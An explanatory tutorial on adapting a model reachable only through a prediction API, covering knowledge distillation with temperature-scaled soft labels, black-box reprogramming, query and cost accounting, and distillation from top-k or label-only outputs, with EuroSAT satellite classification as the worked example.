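# Adapting a black-box model through its prediction API: knowledge distillation, zeroth-order optimisation and their query costs

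## Adapting a model that can only be queried

A prediction API is an online service that runs a machine-learning model on a customer's input and returns the output. The provider keeps the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, on its own servers. Companies sell access to image classifiers, content filters and large language models this way. Some customers want to adapt a model because it does poorly on a task the provider did not have in mind, such as sorting satellite photographs by land use.

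A customer who has only the API cannot continue training the model's weights, which leaves two main options. In distillation, the customer sends inputs to the API model (the model behind the API) and trains a local model, the student, to reproduce its answers. In zeroth-order optimisation, the customer keeps using the API model but searches for a better way of presenting inputs to it, judging each small change by the outputs alone. The two methods need very different numbers of queries, where a query is one input that the customer sends and the API answers. Distillation also leaves the customer with something like a copy of part of the provider's model, so the interests of customers and providers begin to conflict.

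### What the API hides

A classifier assigns an input to one of $K$ classes. Its last layer produces one raw score per class; these scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that are all positive and sum to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

A toy classifier with three classes might output logits of 2 for forest, 1 for pasture and 0 for river. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

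Training needs a measure of how wrong such an answer is, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right class. If the picture shows a forest, the loss is $-\ln 0.665 \approx 0.41$. If it shows a river, the loss is about 2.41.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number in the model. Each slope is how fast the loss rises as that number increases slightly. Gradient descent moves every number a small step against its slope, recalculates the slopes, and repeats this many thousands of times. For softmax and cross-entropy together, the slopes with respect to the logits equal $p - y$, where $y$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. In the forest example the slopes are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, so a descent step raises the forest score and lowers the other two. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (Zhang, Cai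 and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula $p - y$ in its analysis of how well a local model can stand in for an API model.

Backpropagation is the standard way to carry these slopes from the output back to whatever one wants to tune. Suppose the customer wants to tune some numbers $W$ that alter the input $x$ before it goes to the API. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p}\cdot\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial W}$$

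The customer can compute the first factor from the formula for the loss, and the last from their own preprocessing code. They cannot compute the middle factor, which describes how the API model's output responds to each part of its input, because that requires the weights of every layer and the API returns only $p$. Distillation replaces the API model with a student, for which the customer can compute every factor. Zeroth-order optimisation keeps the API model and estimates the whole product from differences in the loss.

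### How much comes back

APIs differ a good deal in how much of $p$ they return, and much of what follows depends on this.

The most detailed output a prediction API returns is a probability for every class. The classic example is an image classifier with a fixed list of classes. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020) assumed this form of output in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, when they first applied reprogramming (discussed below) to models behind an API. Zhang and colleagues also assume it, and call it "the most constrained access scenario". That description is fair if the comparison is with methods that need a model's internal features, but otherwise a little odd, since most customers of a commercial language model in 2026 get less information.

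Some narrower services still return numbers of this sort. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a developer reference page, describes moderation results with a score for every category of harmful content. These are separate scores rather than one softmax distribution, because a message can be both violent and sexual. In October 2026 the company also released the Decisions API, which OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes as a fast service for questions with bounded answers, about text or images. For a yes-or-no question it returns a single probability, which is enough to give the whole distribution over the two answers. Willison (2026), in *Release*, asked it whether a picture of two pelicans contained any mammals and got a probability of 0.0. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so either the service rounds or the figure is not a raw softmax output. Either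 possibility is a concern for a customer who hopes to learn from tiny changes in the output.

At the next level of access down, the API returns only the most likely options with their probabilities. Language models are also classifiers, in the sense that they assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in their vocabulary at each position. OpenAI allows developers to request log probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. These may well cover every class in a task with ten classes, each named by a single letter, but cannot cover several hundred. A bigger limitation is that support varies by model. GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model when it came out in September 2026, does not return log probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). The restriction is older than that model. In the developer-forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support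 removed?*, a user reproduced an error message from the GPT-5 series which states that reasoning models do not support log probabilities.

Some services reveal even less and return only the label. A spam filter that marks a message as spam or not works this way, and so, in effect, does a chat model instructed to reply with only a class name. The label changes only when the input crosses a decision boundary, so most small changes to an input leave the answer unchanged.

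The last type of output is generated text, which chat models normally return. A customer can ask for numbers in the text, as Zhang and colleagues did when they asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to write a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each class. These scores look like softmax outputs, but the model generates them token by token, like any other text. In another forum thread, *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1*, a user who asked for ten decimal places reported getting values like 0.96, 0.2 and 0.3.

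At OpenAI, at least, the strongest general models return the least information about their probabilities, and usable probabilities are available mainly from older models and cheaper special-purpose services. A customer could work around this by asking ten yes-or-no questions about each satellite photograph (is this a forest? is this a river?) and collecting ten probabilities, since OpenAI allows up to 400 questions in a single Decisions request. However, the probabilities might not sum to one, and the answers would come from the small GPT-6 Luna rather than Astra.

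### One set of queries, three aims

People query a model in bulk for at least three reasons. In adaptation, a customer wants better results on their own task and measures success by accuracy on that task. In model extraction, someone wants to copy the model's behaviour or parameters, usually without the provider's permission. The natural measure for a copy of behaviour is fidelity, which is how often the copy gives the same answer as the API model, right or wrong. In evasion, someone wants inputs that the model gets wrong, such as a picture with a faint pattern that causes a classifier to misidentify the object.

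Adapting a model and attacking it can involve identical queries. For example, a log of 160 satellite photographs, with the probabilities that the API returned for each, can be used to train a student model. This is adaptation if the student's owner only wants to sort satellite photographs, and extraction if the owner wants a substitute for the provider's product, but the log is the same in both cases. Evasion attacks use much the same methods as zeroth-order adaptation. An attacker estimates which small change to an image will raise the loss on the right class, while a customer estimates which change will lower it. Tsai and colleagues took both their zeroth-order optimiser and their idea of a learned perturbation from research on attacks, so they named their method black-box adversarial reprogramming (BAR).

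A provider thus sees the queries but has to guess their purpose, so it is hard to block one use without hindering the others.

### Reprogramming

A customer who can't access a model's weights fully controls only the input. Reprogramming leaves the model fixed and learns a change to the inputs, called the input prompt, together with an output mapping that translates the model's classes into the customer's. In the work that Tsai and colleagues built on, researchers with full access to a classifier of everyday objects got it to count squares in an image, so that an answer of "dog" might mean three squares.

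For images, the simplest input prompt is a border. In one of their examples a 200 × 200 picture sits in the middle of a 299 × 299 frame, and the frame around it is trainable. Write $X$ for the picture padded with zeros, $W$ for the trainable numbers, and $M$ for a mask that is 0 where the picture sits and 1 in the border. The API then receives

$$\tilde X = X + P, \qquad P = \tanh(W \odot M)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The tanh function keeps every value between −1 and 1, the range the model expects, and since $\tanh(0) = 0$ the picture itself passes through untouched. The same border goes round every picture. With three colour channels, a border of this size has about 148,000 adjustable numbers. The version of BAR that Zhang and colleagues ran on satellite images had about 37,000, which is still a lot of slopes to estimate without a gradient.

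The output mapping can be very crude. Tsai and colleagues wanted to detect autism spectrum disorder from maps of correlations between brain regions, using classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes. One of their illustrations assigns three types of fish to the diagnosis: the score for autism is the average of the probabilities for tench, goldfish and hammerhead. In general, if a set $S$ of the model's labels stands for the customer's class $j$, then

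$$h_j(F(\tilde X)) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} F_s(\tilde X)$$

where $F_s$ is the probability the API returns for label $s$. The fish have nothing to do with autism, of course. To choose the sets, the researchers ran the pictures through the classifier before any training and matched the customer's classes to labels according to how often each label came up, which worked better than matching at random. Nothing in this step needs a gradient. With a vision-language model such as CLIP, which compares a picture with class names that the user types in, the mapping drops out altogether, because the user can type "forest" and "river" directly.

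The customer still has to choose $W$, by looking for the border that minimises a loss such as cross-entropy on the mapped scores. Evaluating this loss for a given border takes one query per training picture, but the customer can't differentiate it through the API, so zeroth-order methods are usually used. Tsai and colleagues reprogrammed commercial classifiers from Clarifai and Microsoft this way for the autism task, at a total cost of under $24.

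Reprogramming can lower accuracy on some tasks even with exact gradients, so reducing the number of queries will not make it useful for every task. Zhang and colleagues also tuned input prompts for CLIP with exact gradients, which requires access to the weights. This raised accuracy from 47.9% to 90.9% on satellite images but lowered it from 85.9% to 81.6% on Food101, a set of food photographs.

### What to count

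A fair comparison of the two routes needs a ledger with four entries. The first is queries during training. The second is queries during later use, which papers sometimes leave in the background although a busy application can run up more of these than of the first kind. For $N$ inputs after training, the total is

$$Q = Q_{\text{train}} + cN$$

with $c = 0$ for a student that runs on the customer's own machine and $c = 1$ for a reprogrammed API model, which still has to see every new input.

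The third entry is money, which is only loosely related to the query count. Zhang and colleagues paid $14.60 to have GPT-4o classify 8,100 pictures, or about 0.18 cents a picture. But language-model providers charge by the token, and their prices vary widely. In September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the same day at prices that differed by a factor of twenty. In July it had cut the price of an earlier small model by 80%. Because dollar figures in papers go out of date within months, query counts are better for comparing methods, though dollars still matter when deciding whether adapting a model is worthwhile.

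The fourth entry is local computing. Calling an API takes no graphics hardware. The method of Zhang and colleagues trains a small layer on the API's outputs and then tunes an input prompt locally. In their measurements on the satellite task, it peaked at 2.8 gigabytes of graphics memory, while tuning a prompt by backpropagation through CLIP itself took 11.9 gigabytes. An ordinary gaming card can handle their method, so local computing is rarely the deciding factor for image classifiers of this size.

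### The running example

All comparisons use EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images in 10 classes of land use and land cover. The customer has 160 labelled images, 16 per class, drawn at random, and the test set has 8,100 images. Guessing would score about 10%. Every method uses the same 160 labels, so the comparisons exclude labelling costs.

Zhang and colleagues tested four API models on this task: CLIP, the open multimodal model LLaVA, GPT-4o and a commercial classifier from Clarifai. CLIP and LLaVA have public weights, so their APIs are simulated, and the results can be compared with those from exact gradients. GPT-4o and Clarifai are real paid services, though OpenAI has scheduled GPT-4o's shutdown for 14 January 2027. Without adaptation, CLIP classifies 47.9% of the test images correctly, LLaVA 40.1% and GPT-4o 59.4%. Clarifai has no such baseline because its fixed list of classes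 does not match EuroSAT's.

With 8,100 test images, the sampling error on an accuracy figure is at most about half a percentage point, and the random choice of only 160 training images adds more, so a gap of a point or so between methods is weak evidence that one is better. Results on EuroSAT also overstate how much adaptation usually helps, because the unadapted models do poorly on it and have a lot of room to improve. A customer using CLIP on food photographs would have much less.

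## Training a student on temperature-scaled outputs

On the EuroSAT task, distillation starts with a short script that sends each of 160 photographs to the API once and stores the ten probabilities returned for each. The customer then trains a student, often a released network already trained on general photographs, until its outputs resemble the stored ones. Training usually makes hundreds of passes over the photographs, but every pass reuses the stored probabilities, so the total stays at 160 queries.

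Randomly altering the training pictures can greatly increase the number of queries. Image classifiers are often trained on pictures that are cropped, flipped or blended at random, so that the network sees a slightly different version on each pass through the data. Frank and Davis (2026), in *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation*, ran the teacher (the model that the student learns from) on their own machines and gave every altered picture to both teacher and student, for up to 1,024 passes. Through an API, the same method would take 163,840 queries for 160 photographs. A customer can instead pair each altered picture with the stored answer for the original. This needs no further queries, but the target is wrong whenever a crop removes the feature that the answer depends on, such as a river.

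### The loss

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and the loss that most people still use. Write $v_i$ for the API model's logits and $z_i$ for the student's. Both get divided by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}, \qquad q_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ these are the ordinary probabilities, and a higher $T$ makes them flatter. The loss on one photograph with true class $y$ is

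$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \ln \frac{p_i^{(T)}}{q_i^{(T)}} \;-\; (1-\lambda)\ln q_y^{(1)}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The last term is the cross-entropy on the true label, at $T = 1$. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms, and a customer without labels sets it to 1. After training, the student runs at $T = 1$.

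Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a low weight on the true labels. That weighting suits a teacher that is nearly always right. Unadapted CLIP gets fewer than half of the EuroSAT test images right, and a student that copied it perfectly would do no better. A customer with such a weak teacher has to train the student on the true labels too, either by using a smaller $\lambda$ or, as Zhang and colleagues did, in a separate stage after the student has learned from the API's answers.

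### The gradient, and where $T^2$ comes from

Only part of the divergence depends on the student, namely $C = -\sum_j p_j^{(T)} \ln q_j^{(T)}$. Writing out the softmax gives

$$\ln q_j^{(T)} = \frac{z_j}{T} - \ln \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

A small increase in $z_i$ changes the first term at rate $1/T$, but only when $j = i$. It changes the second term at rate $q_i^{(T)}/T$ for every $j$. Since the $p_j^{(T)}$ sum to one, the slope comes out as

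$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}\left(q_i^{(T)} - p_i^{(T)}\right)$$

At $T = 1$ this is the familiar output-minus-target slope, with the API's soft label as the target.

One factor of $1/T$ is visible in the formula. Another hides in the difference between the distributions, because a higher temperature pushes both towards uniform and therefore towards each other. When $T$ is large compared with the logits, $e^x \approx 1 + x$, so

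$$q_i^{(T)} - p_i^{(T)} \approx \frac{1 + z_i/T}{K + \sum_j z_j/T} - \frac{1 + v_i/T}{K + \sum_j v_j/T}$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves a softmax unchanged, so nothing is lost by shifting each set of logits to average zero. Both denominators then equal $K$, and

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{z_i - v_i}{K T^2}$$

Without a correction, raising $T$ from 10 to 20 would cut the soft-label part of the gradient to about a quarter and leave the true-label part unchanged. Multiplying the soft-label loss by $T^2$ keeps the relative sizes of the two parts roughly constant while the customer tries different values of $T$.

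The corrected gradient, $(z_i - v_i)/K$, is the gradient of $\frac{1}{2K}\sum_j (z_j - v_j)^2$. At high temperature, distillation is therefore least-squares matching of logits. Caruana and his collaborators used this method to compress models before Hinton and colleagues generalised it.

Raising the temperature can strengthen the correction a student receives for misranking unlikely classes. Suppose the API gives a photograph probabilities of 0.90 for forest, 0.09 for pasture and 0.01 for river, while the student gives 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09. The student ranks forest first, as the API does, but swaps the other two. With the $T^2$ factor included, the slope of the loss with respect to the student's river logit is 0.08 at $T = 1$, 0.30 at $T = 2$ and 0.50 at $T = 4$, and it tends to 0.73 as $T$ grows. The correction is therefore about six times as strong at $T = 4$ as at $T = 1$.

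Giving more weight to the classes the teacher ranks low doesn't always help the student. Hinton and colleagues point out that the teacher's training barely constrains its very negative logits, since lowering a wrong class's probability from 0.0001 to 0.00001 hardly changes the loss, so these logits may be mostly noise.

### Softening probabilities without the logits

All of this uses $v_i$, and the API returns only $p_i$. Fortunately the logits are recoverable up to a shift. Taking logarithms of the softmax gives

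$$\ln p_i = v_i - \ln \sum_j e^{v_j}$$

The last term is the same number for every class, and the softmax ignores it. The customer can therefore put $\ln p_i$ wherever the formulas have $v_i$:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{(\ln p_i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(\ln p_j)/T}} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Zheng and Yang (2024) prove this equality in *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* and call the right-hand side a power transform. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) used the same trick for a different reason in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*. Their teachers were ensembles that averaged the networks' probabilities. Such an average has no logits of its own, so they used its logarithm instead.

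For the photograph above, $T = 2$ means taking square roots: 0.949, 0.300 and 0.100, which add up to 1.349. Dividing by the sum gives about (0.70, 0.22, 0.07). At $T = 4$ the fourth roots are 0.974, 0.548 and 0.316, and the target becomes about (0.53, 0.30, 0.17). The order stays the same, but the ratio of pasture to river falls from 9 to 3 at $T = 2$ and 1.7 at $T = 4$. The customer does these calculations on their own machine, so trying another temperature requires no further queries.

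The method depends on how many digits the API returns. If the model assigns a photograph probabilities of (0.996, 0.003, 0.001), $T = 4$ gives a useful target of about (0.71, 0.17, 0.13). If the service rounds to two decimals, the customer receives (1.00, 0.00, 0.00). Zero to any positive power is zero, so the target is (1, 0, 0) at every temperature, which is a hard label that gives only the winning class.

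If each zero is replaced with a small number, the result depends heavily on the number chosen. At $T = 4$, a floor of 0.005 gives about (0.65, 0.17, 0.17), while a floor of one in a million gives (0.94, 0.03, 0.03). Neither recovers the fact that pasture was likelier than river. Rounding does much less damage to the first photograph. Its 0.01 could be anything between 0.005 and 0.015, which puts the target for river between 0.15 and 0.19 at $T = 4$. Rounding loses the most information where the model is most confident, and for a good model on an easy task that may be most of the photographs.

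Language-model APIs return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, if they return any. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tested a similar restriction in *Distillation Scaling Laws* to save storage. With their vocabulary of 32,168 tokens, saving the full distribution at every position of a large collection of web text would have taken about 260 petabytes. Keeping only the 128 most likely tokens raised the student's cross-entropy by 0.11, but when they gave 30% of the weight to the true next token, the student came within 0.01 of one trained on full distributions. This is encouraging for customers who have true labels, although OpenAI returns at most 20 tokens, far fewer than 128.

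### Why soft labels teach more than hard ones

Hinton and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's outputs at $T = 20$.

They then removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised most of the 3s in the test set, misclassifying 133 of 1,010. Most of these errors occurred because the student's bias term for the class "3" was too low. After they raised it, the student misclassified only 14. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits, which hard labels do not include.

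Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, explain the benefit of soft labels without relying on digits resembling each other. Suppose that, of all satellite photographs that look like a certain one, 70% show forest and 30% pasture, and that the student currently assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The correct slope on its forest logit is $0.6 - 0.7 = -0.1$, which a soft label of (0.7, 0.3) gives for every photograph. Hard labels give −0.4 for 70% of the photographs and +0.6 for the rest, which averages −0.1. The student would need about 21 such photographs before the random error in the average slope was as small as the slope itself.

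In general, write $\ell$ for the student's loss on a photograph $x$ with a randomly drawn label $y$. Its variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\ell] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big(\mathrm{Var}[\ell \mid x]\big)$$

The loss on a sample varies with which photographs are in it and which label each photograph happened to get. Training on the true class probabilities, $p^*$, removes the variation due to labels, so the sample loss is a less variable estimate of the loss on new photographs. In a simulation where Menon and colleagues knew $p^*$, the advantage over hard labels was largest for small samples, such as a customer's 160 photographs.

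An API model returns its own estimate $p$, of course, and $p$ may be wrong. Let $R$ be the student's expected loss on new data and $\tilde R$ its loss on $N$ stored soft labels. For any fixed student,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R - R)^2\big] \le \frac{1}{N}\mathrm{Var}\Big[\sum_i p_i \ell_i\Big] + c^2 \big(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p - p^*\rVert\big)^2$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss if the label is $i$ and $c$ is a constant. More queries shrink the first term and do nothing for the second. If the API model's probabilities are poor on satellite photographs, sending ten times as many will not help with that. The bound assumes that teacher and student learned from separate data, which is usually a fair assumption for a customer with private photographs.

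On this view, a good teacher has good probabilities, which is not the same as being accurate. Menon and colleagues built artificial teachers with identical accuracy but increasingly distorted probabilities, and the students got worse as the distortion grew. They also trained networks of increasing depth on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and distilled each into the same shallow student. The deepest teachers were the most accurate, but the best student came from a 14-layer teacher, which had the best probabilities.

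*Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction* (2023) finds that distillation removes only some of the noise in the training steps, because the teacher's errors bias the loss. In *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026), students trained more steadily and were more accurate when their teachers' predictions were closer to the true probabilities.

The variance argument seems right but incomplete. People rarely disagree about an MNIST digit, so there is little label noise to remove, yet soft labels halved the errors there. The experiment with the missing 3s suggests that the student also learns which classes resemble each other. Frank and Davis tested this more directly by replacing the teacher's softened outputs with targets that were just as flat on average but gave every losing class the same probability. Students did worse on these targets, even at temperatures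 so high that the teacher's probabilities for the losing classes differed by only around 0.0001. This is a problem for a customer whose API rounds small probabilities to zero, because replacing those zeros with a floor value produces the same kind of target.

### Accurate students are often poor copies

Stanton and colleagues found that a distilled student usually does not fully reproduce its teacher's answers, even after long training. They distilled an ensemble of five networks into a single network on CIFAR-100 and measured fidelity, the share of test images on which student and teacher gave the same answer. Plain distillation at $T = 4$ reached 84.5%, and the best of many data augmentation methods reached 86%. Students of a completely different teacher agreed with the original teacher nearly as often, so much of the agreement came from student and teacher both being correct.

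The main obstacle was optimisation, rather than the student's size or a shortage of data. Students with the same architecture as their teacher also failed to match it, although a perfect copy was possible. In a simplified test with identical small networks, the student disagreed with its teacher even on the training images, where agreement was 79% after 300 passes and 83% after 5,000. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when the researchers replaced the random starting weights with a blend of random weights and 37.5% of the teacher's weights. An API customer can't do this without access to the teacher's weights. On the much easier MNIST digits, with a small network and plenty of extra images, agreement did pass 99%.

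Low fidelity to the teacher does not necessarily matter for adaptation. When Stanton and colleagues distilled a single network into one with the same architecture, extra training images raised fidelity but lowered accuracy, because the student had been more accurate than its teacher. When the teacher was an ensemble of networks, extra images raised both. Later results are also mixed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that on small image datasets, the students that gained most from distillation also matched their teachers more closely, while *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak relation in language models.

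If the teacher is CLIP, a student's accuracy and its agreement with the teacher are bound to conflict on EuroSAT. CLIP gets 47.9% of the images right, so a student with 90% accuracy could agree with it on at most those images plus the 10% that the student gets wrong, or 57.9% in total. This student would suit a customer who wants accurate predictions, but not someone who wants a copy of CLIP. Even with every probability at full precision, distillation is therefore a more reliable way to get a useful model than to get a faithful one.

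### Choosing the temperature

Advice on $T$ varies a lot. For language models, Luong and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, directly disagree with Busbridge and colleagues.

| Study | Setting | Best $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton and colleagues | Digits, student with 300 or more units per layer | Anything above 8 |
| Hinton and colleagues | Digits, student with 30 units per layer | 2.5 to 4 |
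| Menon and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 3 |
| Frank and Davis | Photographs, long training, teacher with broad pretraining | Often 10 or more |
| Frank and Davis | Photographs, teacher trained only on the task | Often 1 |
| Luong and Chen | Small language models that follow instructions | About 2.5 to 3.5 |
| Busbridge and colleagues | Language models trained from scratch | 1 |

The best temperature depends partly on the student's size, the teacher and the length of training. A very small student can't match the teacher's full output, so it does better at a moderate temperature, which lets it neglect the least likely classes. A high temperature brings out how the teacher ranks the classes below its top choice, which helps only if that ranking is informative. Frank and Davis found that teachers with broad pretraining and light fine-tuning had informative rankings, and that long fine-tuning made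 them less informative. High temperatures also did badly on car models and closely related bird species, where the teacher's pretraining had covered only broader categories such as "passenger car". With plain gradient descent, low temperatures did better in short runs and high ones in long runs.

In image classification, temperature has a fairly small effect. One of Frank and Davis's students scored 84.2% on CIFAR-100 at $T = 1$ and 85.0% at $T = 20$. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), which blends training images, reports a slight decline between $T = 4$ and $T = 10$. *Dynamic Temperature Scheduler for Knowledge Distillation* (2025) argues for changing the temperature during training, but Frank and Davis tried this in early experiments and saw no gain worth the effort. They also compared the original loss with seven newer ones, and none beat it consistently. Zheng and Yang, however, report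 better students when they soften only the teacher's outputs.

For language models the effect can be much larger. Luong and Chen raised a small student's average score for overlap with reference answers from 19.7 to 25.5 by tuning $T$. Busbridge and colleagues found $T = 1$ best, but they measured how well the student predicts ordinary text. The different measures may explain the disagreement, though nobody seems to have tested both on the same models.

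A EuroSAT customer should probably start with a temperature of 1 or 2. Aerial views of land use differ from the images a general photograph classifier learned from, so its ranking of the classes it didn't choose may not mean much. Zhang and colleagues used $T = 1$. Trying several temperatures needs no extra queries, but comparing them requires labelled images that the student hasn't seen. If the customer holds back 40 of the 160, an accuracy of about 80% has a standard error of 6 points, which is far too large to detect a one-point difference.

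### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how good a model will be from its size and the amount of training data. Busbridge and colleagues fitted one for distillation, using language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and up to 512 billion tokens of text. In outline it is

$$L_S = L_T + g\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

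where $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the cross-entropies of student and teacher on real text, $N_S$ is the student's size and $D_S$ the number of tokens it trains on. $A$, $B$ and the exponents are fitted constants. The factor $g$ describes how hard this teacher is for this student to imitate, and depends on how strong a learner each of them is. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%. The teacher's size and training data made no difference except through $L_T$.

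The fit includes a capacity gap: beyond some point, a better teacher produces a worse student because the student can't reproduce the teacher's better probabilities. Menon and colleagues' explanation for their 14-layer network, which blames the teacher's probabilities, doesn't work here, because the stronger teachers in this study do better on cross-entropy, one of the measures of probability quality that Menon and colleagues recommend. The stronger of two APIs may therefore not be the better teacher, and at 160 queries each, a customer can easily try both.

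The law also says when distillation is worth the computing. With a teacher that already exists, the cost is roughly

$$3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T)D_S$$

where $F(N)$ is the number of operations a model of size $N$ needs to process one token and $N_T$ is the teacher's size. The first term is the student's training and the second is running the teacher, which an API customer pays for as the query bill. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain budget, which grows with the student's size. If someone has to train the teacher as well, for the sake of a single student, ordinary training wins throughout.

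An API customer is well placed on that last condition, since the provider has already paid for the teacher. The budget limit is harder to apply to satellite photographs, because someone has to label each one by hand. In language modelling the next word serves as the label, so ordinary training can always have more data. A customer with 160 labels and thousands of unlabelled photographs will run out of labels long before ordinary training catches up, and the API's answers are the only targets available for the unlabelled photographs.

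## When the API returns only labels or text, and which inputs to send

Few commercial APIs return a probability for every class, so a customer who wants to distil the model behind one usually has to guess the missing probabilities or recover them with more queries. Guessing works surprisingly well as long as the API returns at least one score. Recovering probabilities from labels alone is possible, but it takes so many queries that distillation loses its main advantage.

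### A few scores

Suppose an API returns only the top two of ten classes for a photograph, with forest at 0.90 and pasture at 0.09. The other eight classes share the remaining 0.01 in unknown proportions, and the simplest approach is to set them to zero. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, tried this while copying a classifier with 256 classes. The copies kept 91% of the original accuracy with two scores per image, 96% with five, and 76% to 84% with only the label.

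Rounding every probability to two decimals reduced performance by only about 1%, probably because training used $T = 1$, where a class with a probability of 0.003 hardly affects the loss. The same rounding does more damage at higher temperatures.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *DINE*, spread the missing probability evenly instead. If the API returns the top $k$ of $K$ classes, the target is

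$$\tilde p_i = \begin{cases} p_i & \text{if class } i \text{ is in the top } k \\[4pt] \dfrac{1 - \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} p_j}{K - k} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the example, each of the eight filled-in classes gets 0.00125. This is harmless at $T = 1$, but at $T = 4$ the customer's guesses for these classes make up about half of the target that the student learns from for this photograph.

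A customer can also avoid guessing by treating the eight classes as one. The loss then compares the student's total probability for them with the 0.01 left over:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in \text{top } k} p_i \ln q_i \;-\; \Big(1 - \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} p_i\Big) \ln \sum_{i \notin \text{top } k} q_i$$

This uses everything the API returned and leaves the student free to divide the remainder as it likes.

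### One score

DINE normally uses $k = 1$, so it needs only the top class and its score. For the photograph above, the target is 0.90 for forest and about 0.011 for each of the other nine classes. Ordinary label smoothing also moves a little probability from the chosen class to the others, but it moves the same amount for every photograph. In DINE the amount depends on the API model's confidence, so a top score of 0.40 pushes the student towards the chosen class much less strongly than a score of 0.90.

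Liang and colleagues designed the method for a user whose unlabelled pictures look different from the API model's training pictures. They compared several kinds of output on three object-recognition tasks. In one task, the API model was trained on clip art and the user's pictures were artworks.

| Output used for training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the API model's own accuracy) | 62.8% |
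| Label only | 70.4% |
| Label with ordinary smoothing | 71.3% |
| Top class and its score | 74.1% |
| Top three classes and their scores | 74.4% |
| All probabilities | 74.3% |

The last three results are too close to separate, since accuracy on one of the tasks varied by about two points between runs. On this evidence, a single score is nearly as useful as the whole distribution. Frank and Davis found instead that students did worse when all classes other than the top one had the same probability. Liang and colleagues explain their result by suggesting that the API model ranks those other classes badly on unfamiliar pictures. If so, the two findings are compatible. The EuroSAT customer, who has satellite photographs, is probably closer to the case Liang and colleagues studied.

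The students beat the API model even with bare labels because DINE also learns from the structure of the user's pictures. After each pass through the data, it replaces each stored target with 60% of the old target and 40% of the student's current prediction, which gradually corrects some of the API model's errors. It also trains the student to be confident about each picture while using all the classes about equally often overall. Removing this objective cut the average from 74.1% to 68.2%, a bigger loss than removing the scores. The objective suits a collection with similar numbers of each class, like EuroSAT, but would be a poor fit for an archive that was nine-tenths forest.

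### Only the label

Wang (2021), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model*, showed how to build soft labels from an API that returns only the predicted class. If a small change to a forest photograph is enough for the API to label it pasture, the original photograph should get a fairly high probability for pasture. The customer therefore measures how far each photograph is from the decision boundary with every other class.

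To find the boundary between forest and pasture, the customer takes one photograph of each and blends them half and half. If the API returns "forest", the boundary lies between the blend and the pasture photograph, so the customer next tries the image halfway between those two. Each halving takes one query, so 17 queries locate the boundary to within a hundred-thousandth of the distance between the original photographs.

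The nearest point on the boundary probably isn't on the line between those two photographs, so Wang's full method also searches along the boundary. It measures the distance using zeroth-order gradient estimation. The method adds 200 small random patterns, one at a time, to the picture at the boundary and queries the API for each. It then averages the patterns, counting those that produce "pasture" as positive and the others as negative, and the average points roughly straight across the boundary. The method takes a step in that direction and repeats the halving from the original photograph, which usually gives a closer boundary point.

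Write $r_n$ for the distance from a photograph of class $m$ to the boundary with class $n$, and $S = \sum_{n \ne m} 1/r_n$. Wang sets the logits to

$$a_m = \frac{1}{S}, \qquad a_n = \frac{1}{r_n S^2} \quad (n \neq m)$$

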